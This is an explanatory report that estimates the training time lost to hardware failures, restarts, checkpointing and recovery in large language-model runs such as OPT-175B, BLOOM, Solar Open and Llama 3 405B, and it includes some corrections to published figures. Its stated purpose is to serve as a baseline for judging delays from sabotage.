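# Hardware failures in large AI training runs as a baseline for sabotage-induced delay

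## How a hardware failure costs training time

Training a large AI model means repeating the same kind of calculation many times. Each repetition, called a step, slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to reduce its errors on the training data. Developers run these steps for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic. An accelerator is either a GPU, usually Nvidia's, or a TPU, designed by Google. Accelerators sit in servers, most often eight GPUs or four TPUs to a machine, and a fast network joins the servers into a cluster.

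Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* that an Nvidia H100 GPU fails about once per 50,000 hours, or roughly six years. It derives this rate from the 419 unexpected interruptions of Meta's Llama 3 405B training run. At that rate, a job using 100,000 H100s would have a failure about every half hour. Most of these failures cause an interruption, meaning that the training job stops and has to be restarted. Operators also stop jobs on purpose, for maintenance or to change the code, so a useful record counts planned and unexpected interruptions separately.

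Ordinary hardware failures are relevant to sabotage because they show how much disruption developers already handle. Sabotage would add to that delay, and developers would respond with the same spare servers and saved copies of the model that they keep for problems like a burnt-out chip.

### Why one chip stops the others

A cluster usually holds many copies of the model, and each copy works on its own slice of the data. At every step, each copy computes a gradient, a list of how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The copies add their gradients together and all apply the same sum before starting the next step. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each copy is spread over many chips, which pass intermediate results (activations) to one another within the step. *FailBench* (2026), a test suite for recovery methods, notes that this exchange of gradients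 or activations happens on every training step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes large-scale tests on Meta's clusters in which an ordinary step took about 20 seconds.

In synchronous training, the chips' contributions must all be summed before any chip can continue, so if one is missing, every other chip waits. One dead chip in a cluster of 16,000 therefore stops the whole cluster's output until the job restarts. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang et al., 2024) points out that a job that hangs without crashing has the same effect, since all the GPUs then sit idle.

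The communication software adds to the delay. According to Salpekar and colleagues, it typically needs the full list of participants at the start and cannot drop one midway, so the healthy machines have to rebuild their connections too. Some newer systems let the surviving copies of the model continue without the failed one, but most large training systems are still fully synchronous.

After a stop, the job resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters, the optimizer state (running statistics that set the size of each adjustment) and the seeds of the random number generators. A complete checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 takes up more than 500 gigabytes, according to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

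### One interruption, from fault to resumed training

Suppose a GPU develops a memory error a few minutes after the last checkpoint, and its circuits cannot correct the error. The training process on that server crashes, and the processes on the other servers stall the next time they need to exchange data with it.

The time it takes to detect a failure depends on whether the failed process leaves an error message. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when there is a message, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, detects the failure in around 60 seconds and takes another 2 to 15 minutes to find the faulty machine. A process that freezes silently takes longer to detect, because the other chips wait for it until a timer runs out. Zhao and colleagues give a default timeout of ten minutes for NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, while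 Wan and colleagues mention 30 or 60 minutes.

Some faults kill the process but leave the chip usable, so a restart on the same hardware is enough. It is unclear how common these faults are. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites ByteDance figures in which such a restart resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs, and a study on 256 GPUs that puts the share at 73%. If the server must be replaced, the operator uses a spare, which is a working server held in reserve. The 504-GPU cluster in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) had 60 servers for training and 3 spares.

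Without reserved spares, the job has to wait for the scheduler to assign new servers. On Meta's cluster, releasing every GPU and requesting a new set from the internal cloud took up to five minutes. According to Epoch AI, preparing a new server from scratch can take hours. Epoch AI estimates that a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers would need only 480 spare servers, or about 0.4% of the total, if 20 servers failed each hour and each took a day to replace.

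The processes then restart and reconnect. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Each process also loads its part of the checkpoint. The first step after a restart is slow, taking several minutes in some of Meta's tests, because the software compiles code and fills its data queues during that step.

Recovery time runs from the failure until training steps run again. The job must then repeat the steps it lost since the last checkpoint, which is called rework. A failure can happen at any point between two checkpoints, so rework averages half the interval between them.

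Published measurements of the whole sequence differ widely, partly because they cover different portions of it.

| Measurement | GPUs | Time per failure | Includes rework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, earlier methods combined | 64 | 88 seconds | Yes, 53 seconds of it |
| Zhao and colleagues, existing system | 128 | 994 seconds | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, their own system | 128 | 29 seconds | No |
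| Salpekar and colleagues, synchronous recovery | about 98,000 | up to 10 minutes | No |

Of the 994 seconds, detection took 15, reconnecting and loading took 166, and creating software containers and installing packages took the other 813. That setup work had nothing to do with the broken part, and preparing the software in advance cut it to 7 seconds. Much of the recovery time therefore reflects how much engineering effort a developer has put into restarts. The 88 seconds in the top row exclude detection and assume a standby process on a spare server and checkpoints in fast memory.

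Recovery time also varies with the kind of fault. *MoFa* (AIH Training Team, 2025), a model of training performance, draws on the history of a cluster with thousands of GPUs. Mean recovery time was 141 seconds when only processes had to restart, 262 seconds when the affected processes had to move, and 307 seconds when the whole job had to be rescheduled. The team puts the ratio of these cases at roughly 3:6:1, which gives an average of about 230 seconds.

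### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints reduce rework, but saving takes time as well. Four quantities settle the balance: the interval T between checkpoints, the time s to save one, the recovery time R, and the mean time between interruptions M, which is elapsed time divided by the number of interruptions. The share of time lost is then about

s/T + (R + T/2)/M

The term s/T is the fraction of time spent saving, which the job loses whether or not anything breaks. The other term is the time lost to each interruption (recovery plus half an interval of rework) divided by the time between interruptions. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, a note from Nvidia by Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), gives the loss per failure as (M/T)s + T/2 + R, though it uses different symbols. Dividing by M gives the expression above.

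A longer interval lowers the saving cost and raises the rework. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero, −s/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, gives the interval that loses least:

T ≈ √(2sM)

The recovery time R does not appear in the rule because the job spends that time after every failure, however often it saves. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) derived the rule for mainframe jobs. Its example was an IBM 360/50 with 14.72 hours between failures and 15 seconds per save, for which the rule gives a save every 21 minutes.

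A modern run might have M = 180 minutes, s = 10 seconds and R = 10 minutes, which are illustrative values rather than measurements from any run. The best interval is then √(2 × 1/6 × 180), or about 7.7 minutes. Saving takes 2.2% of the time, rework another 2.2% and recovery 5.6%, for a total loss of about 10%. Saving every 2 minutes or every 30 minutes instead raises the loss only to 14.4%.

The other inputs matter more. Halving the recovery time to 5 minutes reduces the loss to 7.1%. Doubling the number of interruptions instead, so that M falls to 90 minutes, raises the loss to about 17%, even after the operator shortens the interval between saves. At the best interval, the total loss is R/M + √(2s/M), so recovery losses grow in proportion to the number of interruptions, while losses from saving and rework grow only with its square root.

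Some published estimates leave out R. Epoch AI's version of the formula has only the saving and rework terms, and it gives a loss of 2.1% with inputs modelled on Llama 3. In the same analysis, recovery takes roughly 5 minutes and a failure occurs about every 3 hours. Including recovery time would add about 2.7 percentage points, more than doubling the estimated loss.

The save time s should include only the time that saving a checkpoint holds up training. Modern systems write most of a checkpoint in the background while training continues. This can take several minutes, but Saxena and colleagues say that saving typically holds up training for only seconds.

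The formula is an approximation, and *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2013) explains when it holds. The paper's fuller expression subtracts the product of the two losses, which would lower the example's 9.9% to 9.7%. More importantly, the reasoning assumes that a second failure rarely happens before the next checkpoint. The paper suggests keeping both the checkpoint interval and the recovery time below about 27% of the time between failures. The example is well within that limit. Meta's estimate for synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs, 10 minutes of recovery for every 18 minutes of elapsed time, is far outside it.

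The averages are also accurate only if failures occur independently. Young noted that in practice they cluster, "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't."

### Comparing one run with another

Effective training time, also called ETTR or goodput, is the share of elapsed time that a run spends on training progress it keeps. Definitions differ slightly between sources. Wan and colleagues divide productive training time by wall-clock time. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) counts only time spent on new data, so the initial start-up and all rework count as losses. *LayerCheck* (2026) divides training time by the sum of training, checkpointing and recovery time, which leaves out the initial start-up. Salpekar and colleagues get 44% for the 100,000-GPU case by subtracting 10 minutes of recovery from 18 minutes, without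 deducting time for saving or rework.

Differences in which losses are counted can be larger than real differences in lost time. The illustrative run has an effective training time of about 90% if every loss is counted and about 94% if only recovery is counted.

The normalized interruption rate is the number of unexpected interruptions per 1,000 accelerators per day, which adjusts for cluster size. A cluster of 16,000 accelerators with an interruption every 180 minutes has 8 interruptions a day, or a rate of 0.5. Some sources count per 1,000 servers instead, which makes the figure eight times as large if each server has eight GPUs.

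### Faults that the count misses

A chip can compute a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Wan and colleagues explain that synchronous training spreads the damage, because one corrupted gradient enters the sum that every copy of the model applies. The time lost then depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed. If the fault is older than the latest checkpoint, that checkpoint may already contain bad numbers, and the job must go back to an earlier one. The repeated work can then far exceed half a checkpoint interval. Saxena and colleagues therefore advise keeping more than one checkpoint. They also find that when detection takes longer than the usual checkpoint interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the detection delay.

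A straggler is a machine that still works but runs slowly. It delays all the others, because each step ends only when the slowest machine finishes. A straggler may not cause a restart, so it may not appear in a count of interruptions, and effective training time can look normal while each step takes longer than it should. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of large jobs (512 to 1,024 GPUs) had stragglers and finished 34.59% late on average. It also cites a study that found stragglers in 42.5% of jobs and 10.4% of GPU hours wasted. That study attributed the stragglers mainly to uneven division of the work and pauses in the software, rather than to broken hardware.

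A correlated failure disables many machines at once through a single cause, such as a loss of power, cooling, network or storage. The formula's assumption that R is modest and steady then fails, because a few spare servers cannot replace a building without electricity, and recovery takes as long as the repair. For this reason, Epoch AI leaves power outages, fires and earthquakes out of its calculation. It treats them as the main remaining risk once developers keep checkpoints in the memory of neighbouring machines. A correlated failure can erase those checkpoints by disabling the machines that hold them, so a run also needs checkpoints in remote storage to survive one.

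## OPT-175B on 992 GPUs

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. It wanted a model that roughly matched GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and that outside researchers could study. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) is the main account of the run. Meta used 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 124 servers at eight GPUs each, rented from a commercial cloud. In their notes, the engineers call the provider only the "CSP" (cloud service provider), but the tools and storage they mention are Microsoft Azure's.

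Meta published those notes along with the model. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a later family of language models, remarks that developers have rarely released complete logbooks. A reader who posted *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook* on a forum for machine-learning students described the logbook as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people.

### Restarts and replaced servers

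Zhang and colleagues report that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and that the team swapped more than 100 servers out of the job for others.

For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run and ran diagnostic tests on the machines. They cordoned off any server that the tests flagged, so that the job could not use it again, and then resumed training from the last checkpoint. All 992 GPUs sat idle during the tests. If the job had stopped without anyone noticing, they also sat idle until an engineer responded. Meta later automated much of this work, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* credits automated recovery with keeping effective training time above 90% in the Llama 3 run that Meta described in 2024.

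Software restarted the OPT job without an engineer after some failures. Zhang and colleagues inferred the number of these automatic restarts instead of counting them. The team had replaced over 100 servers but had restarted the job by hand only about 35 times, so they estimated that there were 70 or more automatic restarts. This assumes about one replaced server per restart. The true number is lower if the diagnostic tests often flagged several servers at once, and higher if the job often restarted on the same hardware after a temporary fault.

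Taken at face value, the two figures add up to 105 restarts. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, says training took 56 days, which gives one restart every 12.8 hours. Over the 63 calendar days from start to finish, the average is one every 14.4 hours. The normalized interruption rate is therefore 1.7 to 1.9 per 1,000 accelerators per day. Counting only the manual restarts lowers it to about 0.6, so the result depends heavily on the inferred number.

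The higher rate is about 3.5 to 4 times what Epoch AI's estimate for the H100 implies, but it is still plausible for the time. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware failures, cites earlier work that reported a failure every 7.9 hours on 1,024 GPUs. However, the training run for BLOOM, a model of almost the same size, lost only one or two GPUs a week on a cluster of 384.

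The number of replaced servers is harder to reconcile with other records. More than 100 replacements in a cluster of 124 servers is about 40% of the cluster per month, while Li and colleagues cite a study in which 2 to 5% of servers had a hardware failure each month. Some of the replaced servers may have been healthy, since engineers trying to restart a run have good reason to replace any machine they suspect. Some may have been counted more than once because they came back from the provider and failed again. The cluster may also have been unusually unreliable. The *Salamandra Technical Report* describes training on a new cluster, where faulty GPUs are more likely, but it is unclear whether Meta's rented servers were new.

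The interruptions were also unevenly spread. More than 40 occurred in one two-week period, about one every 8 hours, though this count includes infrastructure problems and other outside causes as well as hardware failures. An average over the whole run therefore understates how bad the worst weeks were for the people on call.

### What broke

The OPT paper does not divide the failures by component. Measurements on other clusters give a rough rate for one possible cause, memory errors that the GPU can detect but not correct. *Characterizing GPU Memory Errors*, by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, reports on A100 GPUs in academic supercomputers. The mean time between these errors was about 47 hours on Polaris, which has 2,240 GPUs, and almost the same on Perlmutter, which has 7,534.

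Scaled down to 992 GPUs, the Polaris figure becomes one error every 106 hours and the Perlmutter figure one every 362 hours. Over the OPT run, that would mean between 4 and 14 stops. This is far fewer than the 105 restarts, so either other faults caused most of them, or Meta's GPUs had much worse memory than those in the two supercomputers.

A bad batch of servers could produce a failure record that is unrepresentative of A100s in general. Zhu and colleagues found that errors arrive in bursts and that error rates differ widely between clusters with the same GPU model. Polaris had about 270 times as many uncorrectable errors per GPU per day as Perlmutter.

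### Restarts without a hardware failure

Some of the lost time came from unstable training rather than hardware failures. The loss, which measures the model's error on its training data, should fall as training goes on. In the OPT run it sometimes diverged: it shot up and did not come back down. The engineers found that they could recover by lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

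Zhang and colleagues chose that checkpoint based on two measurements. OPT stored its parameters as 16-bit numbers, which are too coarse to represent very small gradients, so the training software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor to keep the gradients from rounding to zero, and adjusted the factor during training. They noticed that when the loss diverged, this factor tended to crash to zero and the outputs of the model's last layer tended to grow. They looked for restart points where the factor was still at least 1.0 and after which the outputs shrank again.

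Going back that far could delay a run more than an ordinary hardware failure does. As with silent data corruption, the latest checkpoint may already be affected, and the job then has to restart from an older one and discard every step since.

The team also experimented on the live run. It replaced AdamW, the algorithm that turns gradients into adjustments, with a simpler one, SGD, but switched back when progress soon flattened. Resetting the scaling factor helped the run recover from some divergences but not others. These attempts took up part of the 56 or 63 days, but the restarts they required are not among the 35 manual and 70 automatic restarts that Zhang and colleagues attribute to hardware.

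### The deleted cluster

Meta's cloud provider reportedly deleted the entire cluster by accident. The evidence is second-hand. In a Hacker News discussion of the logbook started by the user nharada, another reader quoted a line from it: the provider had "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster when trying to replenish our buffer nodes". Buffer nodes are spare servers, so someone at the provider was apparently topping up Meta's spares when they deleted the working cluster.

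The quoted line has no date and doesn't include the amount of work lost or the recovery time. The run did recover, since Meta finished the model. The engineers' tools had a setting for uploading files to Azure's storage service, which is separate from the training servers. If they had uploaded a recent checkpoint, the deletion would have delayed them by the time needed to obtain 124 servers, test them, restart the job and repeat the steps since that checkpoint.

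Each full day without a cluster would have added a little under 2% to a 56-day run. A comparison with sabotage would need the number of days lost, because this is a rare case of one human action taking away all of a training run's hardware. The incident is evidence that such stops happen and that a run can survive one, but it cannot establish a typical delay.

### How much time the run lost

The time lost to all causes can be estimated from the amount of arithmetic. Meta put the total for the run at 4.3 × 10²³ operations. According to Zhang and colleagues, each GPU reached up to 147 TFLOP/s, or 147 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the training needed

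4.3 × 10²³ / (992 × 147 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.95 million seconds

which is about 34 days. Dividing by the elapsed time gives an effective training time of 61% if the run took 56 days and 54% if it took 63. The remaining 22 to 29 days went on something other than training at full speed. Meta's closing summary of the run lists 1,024 GPUs instead of 992, perhaps because it includes four spare servers, but this changes the 34 days only to 33.

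The estimate overstates the hardware losses because it assumes that the GPUs ran at their best speed throughout. The team increased the training speed partway through the run by moving to a newer version of Megatron, the Nvidia software that splits the model across GPUs. The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumed average speed. The two lower speeds are illustrations, since Meta did not publish an average.

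| Average speed per GPU while training | Days of training needed | Days left over from 56 | Days left over from 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 TFLOP/s | 34 | 22 | 29 |
| 130 TFLOP/s | 39 | 17 | 24 |
| 110 TFLOP/s | 46 | 10 | 17 |

A 25% drop in average speed would therefore account for about half of the apparent loss in the 56-day case. The remaining days must also include time lost to the divergences, the experiments and the deleted cluster. The difference between 56 and 63 days is unexplained. It could be a long outage, or a week that Zhang did not count as part of the training.

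Another way to judge the hardware share is to work out how long each restart would have had to take. Suppose that an automatic restart took an hour, including rework. Seventy of them would take about 3 days, so the 35 manual restarts would have had to average 13 hours each to fill the rest of the 22 days. A single restart could take that long, but 13 hours seems high as an average for a team that worked around the clock. At 4 hours per manual restart, hardware failures would account for about 9 of the 56 days, or 16%. These durations are also assumptions, and the real ones could be worked out from the timestamps in the logbook.

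Zhu and colleagues, who cite the logbook, give a higher figure, stating that Meta spent 18 of 54 days, or 33%, on errors. At their cluster cost of $2,500 an hour, the loss would be about $1.1 million. They do not show how they arrived at 18 days. They give the number of GPUs as about 922, which looks like a typo for 992. With 922 GPUs, the calculation above gives 37 days of training and leaves 17 of the 54, so they may also have subtracted training time from the total, in which case their figure still includes time lost to slow training and divergences.

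### The claim that failures took 56% of the time

Li and colleagues repeat a larger figure, that failures wasted 56% of OPT-175B's training time, which they credit to a 2024 survey of training systems. The survey compares an ideal training time of about 25 days with an actual time of about 57 and attributes the whole difference to failures.

The survey's 56% figure seems to come from its own numbers, since (57 − 25)/57 is 56%. Meta's team also wrote a progress note when the run was 56% complete, but the match looks like a coincidence rather than a misreading of the note.

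The problem is the 25-day figure. The survey does not show how it was calculated, but it probably comes from a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). OPT-175B's training schedule covered 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ operations. At 147 TFLOP/s per GPU, 992 GPUs would take almost exactly 25 days.

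Meta's total of 4.3 × 10²³ is more than a third larger, probably because large training runs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later. Recomputing raises the count from six operations to eight, which gives 4.2 × 10²³, close to Meta's total.

The 147 TFLOP/s very probably includes the repeated work, so the total should include it too. Meta's announcement of the model, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, compares this speed with results that Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware, and Nvidia's formula at the time counted the repeated operations. Including them raises the ideal time from 25 days to 34 and lowers the share of time lost from 56% to 40%.

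Even the 40% covers every cause, including slow training and the team's own experiments. The corrected arithmetic leaves at most 23 days of the 57-day run for everything that went wrong, whereas the survey's figure would imply that Meta lost 32 days to failures alone.

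## BLOOM and other runs on a few hundred GPUs

BLOOM is a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters, about the same size as OPT-175B. Its training began on 11 March 2022, two months after OPT's ended, and went far more smoothly. BigScience, the open research project behind the model, announced at the start that training would take three to four months. Training took about three and a half.

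The BLOOM team used 384 A100 GPUs in 48 servers of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and kept four more servers as spares. It also published the BigScience chronicles, a diary of the problems it met.

### BLOOM's hardware failures

*BLOOM* (2022) reports that one or two GPUs failed each week on average. Over 15 weeks, that is 15 to 30 failures, or 0.37 to 0.74 interruptions per 1,000 accelerators per day. Spare servers took over automatically. The team saved a checkpoint every three hours, so each failure caused 1.5 hours of rework on average, plus the restart. Rework for the whole run would then total about one to two days, which fits the team's judgement that failures did not slow training much. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives the size of each full checkpoint as 2.3 terabytes, which may be why the team did not save more often.

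Four spares would have lasted two to four weeks if every failure had permanently removed a server. So either the computing centre repaired servers during the run, or many failed servers worked again after a restart.

The arithmetic used for OPT gives a rough check on the total time lost. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, which at eight operations per parameter per token makes 5.2 × 10²³ operations. 384 GPUs would need about 100 days for that at the run's best speed of 156 TFLOP/s per GPU. The paper gives the total as 1,082,990 compute hours, which is 108 days if that figure includes the spare GPUs and 118 days if it does not. Effective training therefore took up about 85 to 92% of the run, against 54 to 61% for OPT by the same method.

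Eight operations is the right number only if Meta's team recomputed intermediate results, which it probably did. With six, training would have needed only 75 days, and losing more than a month is hard to reconcile with the few problems the paper describes. With eight, the 9 to 18 days left over are still several times the estimated rework, but an average speed 5% below the best would account for about 5 of them.

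### Stops that were not hardware

BLOOM's longest reported stops, of 5 to 10 hours, came from a bug in PyTorch, the programming library underneath the training code, and a shortage of disk space. One such stop took as much time as redoing the work lost to three to seven GPU failures.

The PyTorch bug was a deadlock, in which processes wait for one another forever. stas00 (2022), one of the project's engineers, reported that in May 2022 the job hung again during a test on validation data. A teammate traced the hang to a known bug that an earlier fix should have removed. The team got around it by loading the validation data without helper processes. According to stas00, loading data this way slows training by 5 TFLOP/s, or about 3% of the run's best speed.

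The BLOOM team ran an hourly script to check that the job was running or queued, but a deadlocked job may well pass that check. Spare servers don't help either, since the same bug can recur on healthy machines.

BLOOM mostly avoided the divergences that had occurred in OPT's training. It used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a much wider range than the one used for OPT, and its loss spiked only once and recovered quickly. The engineers chose bfloat16 because of an earlier failure. Hugging Face recounts that they had spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model in the older format, but it kept diverging.

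Later developers did not always separate hardware failures from other failures. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 A100 GPUs in Nvidia's cloud, with four spare servers. It reports hardware issues "almost every week" and lists 11 types of failure, without counts. Four concern storage, including a full disk and a file-system error that rebooted GPU servers. Two are interruptions of the cloud service. The other five are broken GPUs, unhealthy servers, servers that dropped out, slow GPUs, and timeouts in a test of the communication software.

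The weekly problems reported for K2 therefore cover a wider range than BLOOM's one or two GPU failures a week. They don't include the two long loss spikes after which the team rolled training back, because Liu and colleagues report those separately.

### Failure counts on 504 GPUs

Lablup's report of May 2026 is the most detailed record at this scale. It covers a cluster of 63 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs, on which the Korean developer Upstage trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model. The training job used 60 servers, or 480 GPUs, at a time. Lablup recorded 17 failure events in 55 days and sorted them using categories ByteDance had devised for its own clusters.

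| Type of failure | Events |
|---|---|
| NVLink, the connection between GPUs in one server | 5 |
| Memory errors | 2 |
| GPU no longer visible to its server | 2 |
| GPU execution error | 1 |
| Server unreachable | 2 |
| Other, such as slow performance | 5 |

The numbers are too small to show which part of a B200 server is most likely to fail. They also depend on the monitoring, because Lablup identified GPU faults mainly from error codes that the GPU's driver records, and those codes do not cover network cards or cables between servers.

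A closer review of the same period found 21 server failures in 14 downtimes, since more than one server can fail during a single downtime. Thirteen were GPU hardware failures, four were server slowdowns, and four had no known cause. In 10 cases, an error code immediately identified the faulty server and the time of the failure. The other 11 produced no error code, and the faulty server was difficult to find automatically.

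Two servers accounted for five of the 10 coded failures. One of them failed on 20 October, 9 November and 29 November, each time after running for 45 to 158 hours. A spare server is therefore more useful if the operator keeps the faulty machine out of the job instead of returning it once it seems to work.

Lablup also looked for early warnings among 751 measurements from the servers. No single measurement stood out across failure types, and many signals changed only at the moment of failure. Slow servers were even harder to find because nobody recorded the speed of each training step, so operators noticed them by comparing training sessions.

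### Normalized rates

The records count different events, so the rates below are only roughly comparable.

| Run | GPUs in the job | What the record counts | Average gap | Rate per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 3.5–7 days | 0.37–0.74 |
| K2 | 480 | hardware issues almost every week | about 7 days or less | about 0.3 or more |
| Solar Open | 480 | 14 downtimes in 55 days | 3.9 days | 0.53 |
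| Solar Open | 480 | 23 abnormal terminations in 1,294 hours | 2.3 days | 0.89 |

K2's figure assumes one stop a week, but some weeks may have had several. Solar Open's higher rate includes sessions that operators deliberately ended shortly after a checkpoint, so its rate of unexpected interruptions probably lies between the two values.

All of these are near the 0.48 implied by Epoch AI's estimate for the H100, and well below the 1.7 to 1.9 inferred for OPT. They are too uncertain to show that one cluster was more reliable than another. Even if failures were independent, 14 stops in 55 days would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Other developers had more trouble with rented machines. The AI company Reka, which used clusters from several vendors, reports in *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (2024) that its GPU servers showed "great unreliability".

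### Why on-call staff and ready spares matter

When a run of this size goes several days between failures, a half-hour recovery loses little time, but a failure that nobody responds to until morning loses much more. BLOOM had roughly one failure every five days and saved a checkpoint about every three hours. At those rates, with a half-hour recovery, each failure loses an average of 2 hours including rework, or 1.7% of the time. If the job is instead down for 10 hours waiting for an engineer, the loss rises to 9.6% with the same hardware failure rate.

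Lablup reports 17 cases in which staff restarted training by hand. The median downtime was 3.3 hours, but individual cases ranged from almost nothing to 53 hours. Lablup attributes the long ones to failures at night or at weekends. The longest lasted almost as long as the average time between abnormal terminations, 56 hours.

The cluster's software could also restart a failed job automatically after about 10 minutes. In the four cases where this worked, the median downtime was 1.9 hours, though two of them took 3.25 and 9.65 hours. Comparing these cases with the ones staff handled makes automation look better than it was, because an automatic restart succeeds mainly when the fault is temporary, and staff had to deal with the rest.

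Lablup grouped the automatic restarts into 12 series of attempts and found that 4 series, or 33%, got training going again, compared with 13 of 104 manual starts, or 12.5%. But each series contains several attempts, and counted individually, roughly 4 of 61 automatic retries succeeded, or 7%. Automation helped here because it kept trying while people slept, but it could not repair a persistent fault. One series failed 30 times in a row. The failed series took up about 35 hours, or 2.7% of total training time. Lablup labels these as GPU-hours, but the percentage is correct only if they are hours of elapsed time for the whole job.

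Some retries failed because the cluster could not supply 60 working servers. It had 63 servers in total, but operators often used the three spare places for servers they did not trust. Across 224 sessions in 73 days, three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from the training job. Operators usually excluded a server by starting a small job on it, mostly because they suspected slow performance or communication delays. Other servers went unused only because the job needed 60 of the 63. A count of excluded servers is therefore a poor measure of broken hardware.

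Administrative lapses could also use up the spare servers. After one hardware replacement, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so servers could not rejoin the pool and automatic retries failed for hours.

K2's team kept its four spare servers outside the training pool, swapped one in as soon as a server failed, and relaunched the job. The Salamandra team had no such reserve. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report*, the team had to submit a new job by hand after every error. Once the cluster opened to other users, each new job also waited in the queue until enough servers were free.

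The checkpoint interval matters less than these delays, as long as it is no more than a few hours. Liu and colleagues describe K2's checkpoints as fine-grained, but they saved only 360 over 1.4 trillion tokens. At the speed BLOOM reached, that would be one checkpoint every 5.6 hours, so each failure would lose an average of 2.8 hours of work. With one failure a week, that is less than 2% of training time.

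For Solar Open, Lablup measured the rework directly. The 23 terminated sessions lost an average of 0.98 hours each, close to half of the usual 2.2-hour checkpoint interval, as the formula predicts. Loading the data and checkpoint at the start of a session took another 33 minutes on average. In the cluster's early days, start-up had taken more than 8 hours because of a bottleneck in the shared storage that had not appeared in tests on two to four servers.

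Each save took about 18 seconds, so Young's rule gives an ideal interval of 45 minutes between saves. Saving that often would have cut the time lost to saving and rework from 2.2% to about 1.3%, a reduction of about 11 hours over 1,294 hours of training. The job once stood idle for 53 hours, and restarting it promptly would have saved more than four times as much time.

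## Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs

Llama 3 405B is a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 2,048 servers. That is about 43 times as many GPUs as in the BLOOM training run, where a GPU failed every few days. At the same failure rate per GPU, Meta's cluster would have a failure every two to four hours.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run had 466 interruptions over 54 days, of which 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, but effective training time stayed above 90%. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest.

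The 54 days cover only part of the training run, although Data Center Dynamics, a trade news site, describes them as the whole run. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that covers the whole model family, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model. Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days uses 21.2 million GPU-hours, or about 69% of that total. The full run would have taken at least 78 days. Meta does not explain why it chose these 54.

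### What stopped the run

Meta sorted the 419 unexpected interruptions by cause. The table below lists the largest categories, plus silent data corruption, and compares Meta's published percentages with those calculated from its counts.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share printed by Meta | Share from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 30.1% | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory (HBM3) | 72 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
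| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Ten smaller causes | 36 | 8.7% | 8.6% |
| Total | 419 | 94.9% | 100% |

The first row, for faulty GPUs, contains an error, since 148 of 419 is 35.3%, not 30.1%. The count is almost certainly right, because the counts add up to 419 while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. If the percentage were right, faulty GPUs would have caused 126 interruptions, and 22 would be missing from the table. Someone may have merged a smaller category into the first row and updated only the count.

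Meta's text attributes 58.7% of unexpected interruptions to GPU issues, which is the sum of the printed percentages in the six GPU rows. But the counts in those rows add up to 268, or 64% of unexpected interruptions.

Data Center Dynamics repeated the 30.1%, and Lockwood copied the whole table uncorrected into his online notes on reliability. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) still used the figure. The technology site Notebookcheck made a separate mistake by presenting the percentages as shares of downtime. Meta did not publish downtime by cause, and a rare fault that takes days to find can cause more downtime than many common ones.

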